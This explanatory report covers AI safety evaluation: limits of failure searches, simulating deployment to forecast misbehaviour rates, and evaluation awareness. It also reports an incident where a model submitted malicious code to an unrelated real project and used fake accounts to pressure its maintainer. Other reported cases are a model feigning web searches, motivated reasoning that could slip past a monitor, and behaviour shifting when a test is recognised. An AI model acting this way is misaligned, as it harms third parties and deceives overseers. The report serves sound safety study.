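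Models' own explanations may be more useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of original and altered questions. It found that a model's explanation of its original answer helped predict its answer to the altered question, and helped more than an explanation by another model that had given the same original answer.

Each of Karvonen's labels concerns a single prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters from max and min to a and b. This is strong evidence that the parameter names affected Gemma's answers about that script. Testing the broader failure condition, that Gemma generally misreads functions with such parameter names, requires a random sample of scripts, each shown to Gemma with both sets of names.

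### What a failed search leaves open

A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate. The rule of three applies to independent random draws from the population, but the prompts in a search are selected by the search method and may be concentrated where the model happens to be safe. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), an early paper on automated searches, cautioned that the method might not find every critical failure.

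Murray and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for unwarranted mathematical reasoning. Their search found no violations in three Claude models and few in most others. They note that either the models handle mathematics better or the search was less effective there. For unnecessary code, none of the 75 results for GPT-5.1 was a violation, yet they show GPT-5.1 turning a few sentences about what to do in different weather into a program.

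Interventions that detect no effect have the same limitation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) changed models' internal activity to test whether their explanations draw on the real cause of an answer. Its methods can't detect a link that depends on coordinated changes at several positions, so it concludes that detecting no effect doesn't show that there is none.

Random draws, by contrast, limit how much any condition C can contribute to the overall failure rate, even if nobody has thought of that condition. F is at least s · F(C), so an upper bound on F is also an upper bound on that product for every C. If a model has no failures on 3,000 random prompts, the upper bound on F is 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. This excludes any category that makes up 1% of prompts and on which the model fails more than 10% of the time. It doesn't exclude a category that makes up one prompt in 100,000 and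 on which the model always fails. A search might find such a category with a few thousand queries, but if it doesn't, the upper bound on F is still 1 in 1,000.

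## Evidence from deployed systems and incidents

The most relevant prompt population for a chatbot is the prompts its users send, and the company that runs the chatbot has records of them. The company can test an unreleased model on those prompts, then check after release whether the results were right.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

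1. Draw user messages at random from conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of categories to track.
4. Freeze the instructions for the model that grades each category, and record the share of responses it flags. This share is the forecast.
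5. After the release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations.

The method uses each conversation opening as a prompt and the old traffic as the prompt distribution. With one response per opening, it estimates only the population failure rate.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The 20 categories include hateful content, invented facts and false claims about tool use. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, API traffic, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The forecast and the outcome are both flag rates, so a forecast can be accurate even if false alarms make up much of both.

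### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses adversarially selected prompts (real prompts that made earlier models misbehave). The comparison was possible for nine categories of forbidden content. Over three releases, the real rate in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the existing test did so in seven (54%).

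Three of the six misses for the selected prompts were ties on extremist content, where the test found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was correct nine times and the selected prompts seven times. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than chance, with eight and nine correct out of 14.

Across 60 category-release pairs, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation comes from knowing which categories are common, since the observed rates for GPT-5.4 range from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 responses. For that release, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates.

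Two preregistered tests compare the forecasts for GPT-5.4 more strictly. In both, a forecast p for a category with K flags among N responses gets the score

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. One test asks whether the simulation scores better on average than the "nothing changes" forecast, and the other whether it scores better than a forecast from the selected prompts. If two methods were equally good, each category's difference in score would be as likely to favour one as the other. Nine categories allow 2^9 = 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of these favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real data do, which gives p = 24/512 = 0.047.

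| Version of the forecasts | p-value against "nothing changes" | p-value against selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the release but before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final results do not support the claim that the simulation beats "nothing changes", but they give some support to the claim that it beats the selected prompts. The forecasts made before the release support neither claim. The April forecasts came from a more realistic version of the simulation. After looking at the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its analysis, both of which had favoured the simulation. In one, the team had recorded the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. Because the corrections came so late, Williams and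 colleagues say the result of 0.047 should not be called confirmatory.

False claims about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, close to the simulation's forecast of 198. Fabricated facts rose from 268 to 322, far above its forecast of 127. The good forecast and the bad one nearly cancel in the average score, so the p-value of 0.66 doesn't show that the simulation is useless.

The simulation's predictions were closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine. However, a forecast of no change is bound to miss by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group, and a developer can't know before the release which categories will be in it.

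### The largest miss

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

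A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users' conversations have changed since the sample. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on openings from its own deployment. Write r(5.4) for its real rate in a category, r(5.4 → 5.4) for its simulated rate on its own openings, and r(5.4 → 5.2) for its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's openings, which is the forecast. Then

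r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)].

The first factor on the right measures the error from the environment, because the model and the source of the openings are the same. The second measures the error from changed conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect that their software generated responses differently from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed the difference.

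Rates also changed while a model was in service. The median week-to-week variation within a deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of the weekly variation. Openings from the most recent weeks may therefore give better forecasts.

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents because their results depend on files and websites that keep changing. Using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team had another model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, a GPT-5.4 detector mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it did so 11.6% of the time. A better detector might still find differences.

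### Failures too rare for the simulation

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the method's detection floor as one in 200,000 messages, meaning the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than that. A behaviour that occurs at that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000 responses. If a service handled a billion messages a day, the behaviour would occur 5,000 times a day.

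A kind of failure that nobody has thought of must be more common to be noticed. The third preregistered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new misaligned behaviour in more than 2.86 of 100,000 responses. At that rate, a behaviour should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds of behaviour raises the total chance of error to 5%. The audit of real conversations found no new misaligned behaviour, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

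The calculation assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this is a single case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The automated audit, run afterwards on a simulation of that release, would have found it.

To reach rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that favours openings likely to cause trouble. Another option is to extrapolate from the worst openings, which carries the risks of any extreme-value forecast. Neither method helps if users get a new tool and start kinds of conversations that aren't in the old traffic.

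### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its tendency to reason about whether it is. It weakens claims based on tests because the model may behave differently when it recognises one. Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts that look like ordinary use and never on prompts that look like a test. If 99% of test prompts and 5% of users' prompts look like tests, the failure rate is 0.02% in testing and 1.9% in use. The trigger for failure here is a prompt that looks like ordinary use, which is rare in testing and common in use.

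Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as real use or a test. Two monitors then searched the model's written reasoning, one for statements that it was in an alignment test and the other for any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
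|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

(Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that the developer doesn't share. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task properly.)

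The simulation resembles real use on all three measures, as expected, because it starts from real conversations. The classifier relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Its results show that GPT-5.2 can recognise these tests when asked, but they don't prove that it thought about being tested while working. The monitors provide more direct evidence of that, but they miss anything the model doesn't write down. None of the three measures shows how much awareness of being tested changed the failure rates.

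### A version for outside auditors

Only OpenAI can sample its own traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested what an outsider could do by repeating the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. WildChat is a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to publication in return for free use of older ChatGPT models.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Outside auditors also can't see the model's full reasoning, which the graders use to detect misaligned behaviour such as deliberate fabrication. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though chance could explain the difference.

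An auditor could use WildChat to compare models from several companies on the same conversation openings. Nobody has yet checked forecasts made this way against another company's traffic. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models best because its conversations came from ChatGPT.

### One incident, replayed

Some kinds of failure are discovered only when one happens. Evaluators can learn more about such an incident by replaying it under different conditions.

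In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent had to find hidden data in a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

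Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%). If the runs had been independent, the Clopper–Pearson interval would be 10% to 36%, but one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The 21% therefore describes this exercise as AISI ran it and is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions elsewhere.

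AISI (2026) presented a follow-up in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes how the researchers replayed the worst run. When a task grows too long for a model to process at once, the software replaces the earlier steps with a summary. The researchers made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A separate program with no internet access imitated the tools, so nothing reached the real project.

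They varied how many facts in the summary indicated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. The number of these clarifications ranged from 0 to 16 in steps of two, with 25 runs at each of the nine levels, or 225 per model. A further condition combined all 16 clarifications with an explicit instruction not to attack.

Anthropic ran its own replays, and Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports the results as percentages without giving the number of replays.

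| Source | State of the attack | Change to Mythos 5's notes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Under way | Up to 16 clarifications | Attack rate unchanged; 25 of 25 runs continued with all 16 |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Under way | 16 clarifications and an instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 runs continued |
| Anthropic, in Infobae | Not yet begun | None | 83% began it |
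| Anthropic, in Infobae | Not yet begun | Warning of harm to real people | 13% began it |
| Anthropic, in Infobae | Under way | None | 2% stopped |
| Anthropic, in Infobae | Under way | Evidence that the developers were real | 5% stopped |

The explicit instruction clearly mattered. The 95% intervals are 86% to 100% without it and 2.5% to 31% with it. Timing seems to matter too. In Anthropic's replays, a warning given before the attack began had a large effect. Once the attack was under way, information about real people had little effect in either organisation's replays. Anthropic calls this "momentum", because the model's own progress notes made the strategy look established. The two sets of replays are only loosely comparable, since their wording and starting points differed.

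The original summary called the people "personas", which suggests they were fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such words in every condition, including the one with no clarifications, so their experiment can't show how much that wording contributed to the incident.

They also stopped the replay and asked Mythos 5 about its situation. With about four or more clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. It still attacked when it resumed the task from the same summary. Five other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, though for three of them it largely disappeared when the question was whether the maintainer was real. A test that only asks a model what would be wrong can therefore be misleading about what the model will do.

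When Mythos 5 did answer that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often poor. In 90% of its responses to that question, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid reason the researchers catalogued supported the conclusion that the attack was acceptable. The researchers interpret this as "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded it, but had no access to the training process. Such reasoning can also mislead a judge that relies on it. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the model's attack because the model's reasoning justified it.

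### From one scenario to a hundred

The 225 replays per model all start from one transcript. They can support claims about what changed Mythos 5's behaviour in that situation, but for a claim about cybersecurity exercises in general they count as a single case. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore had software write 100 other scenarios, each with a permitted target and an unrelated third party, and ran each one two to five times per model. This table shows how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to the third party:

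| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

So the conduct occurred in more than one transcript and more than one model. But the rates apply only to scenarios written to offer this temptation, in which every run began with a record of failed attempts. Opus 5.5's 300 runs cover 100 scenarios, so the cautious upper bound on its failure rate in this population is about 3%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would give.

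The two zeros also have different explanations. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly concerned harm and the limits of the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly concerned practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8's rate could also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the text length limit before finishing.

Evaluation awareness makes the improvement in newer Claude models hard to interpret. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack 0% to 13% of the time in Anthropic's replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models have become safer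 or better at recognising such tests.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model more likely to attack, if it concludes that nothing around it is real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, because in July Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated when the target was a real person.
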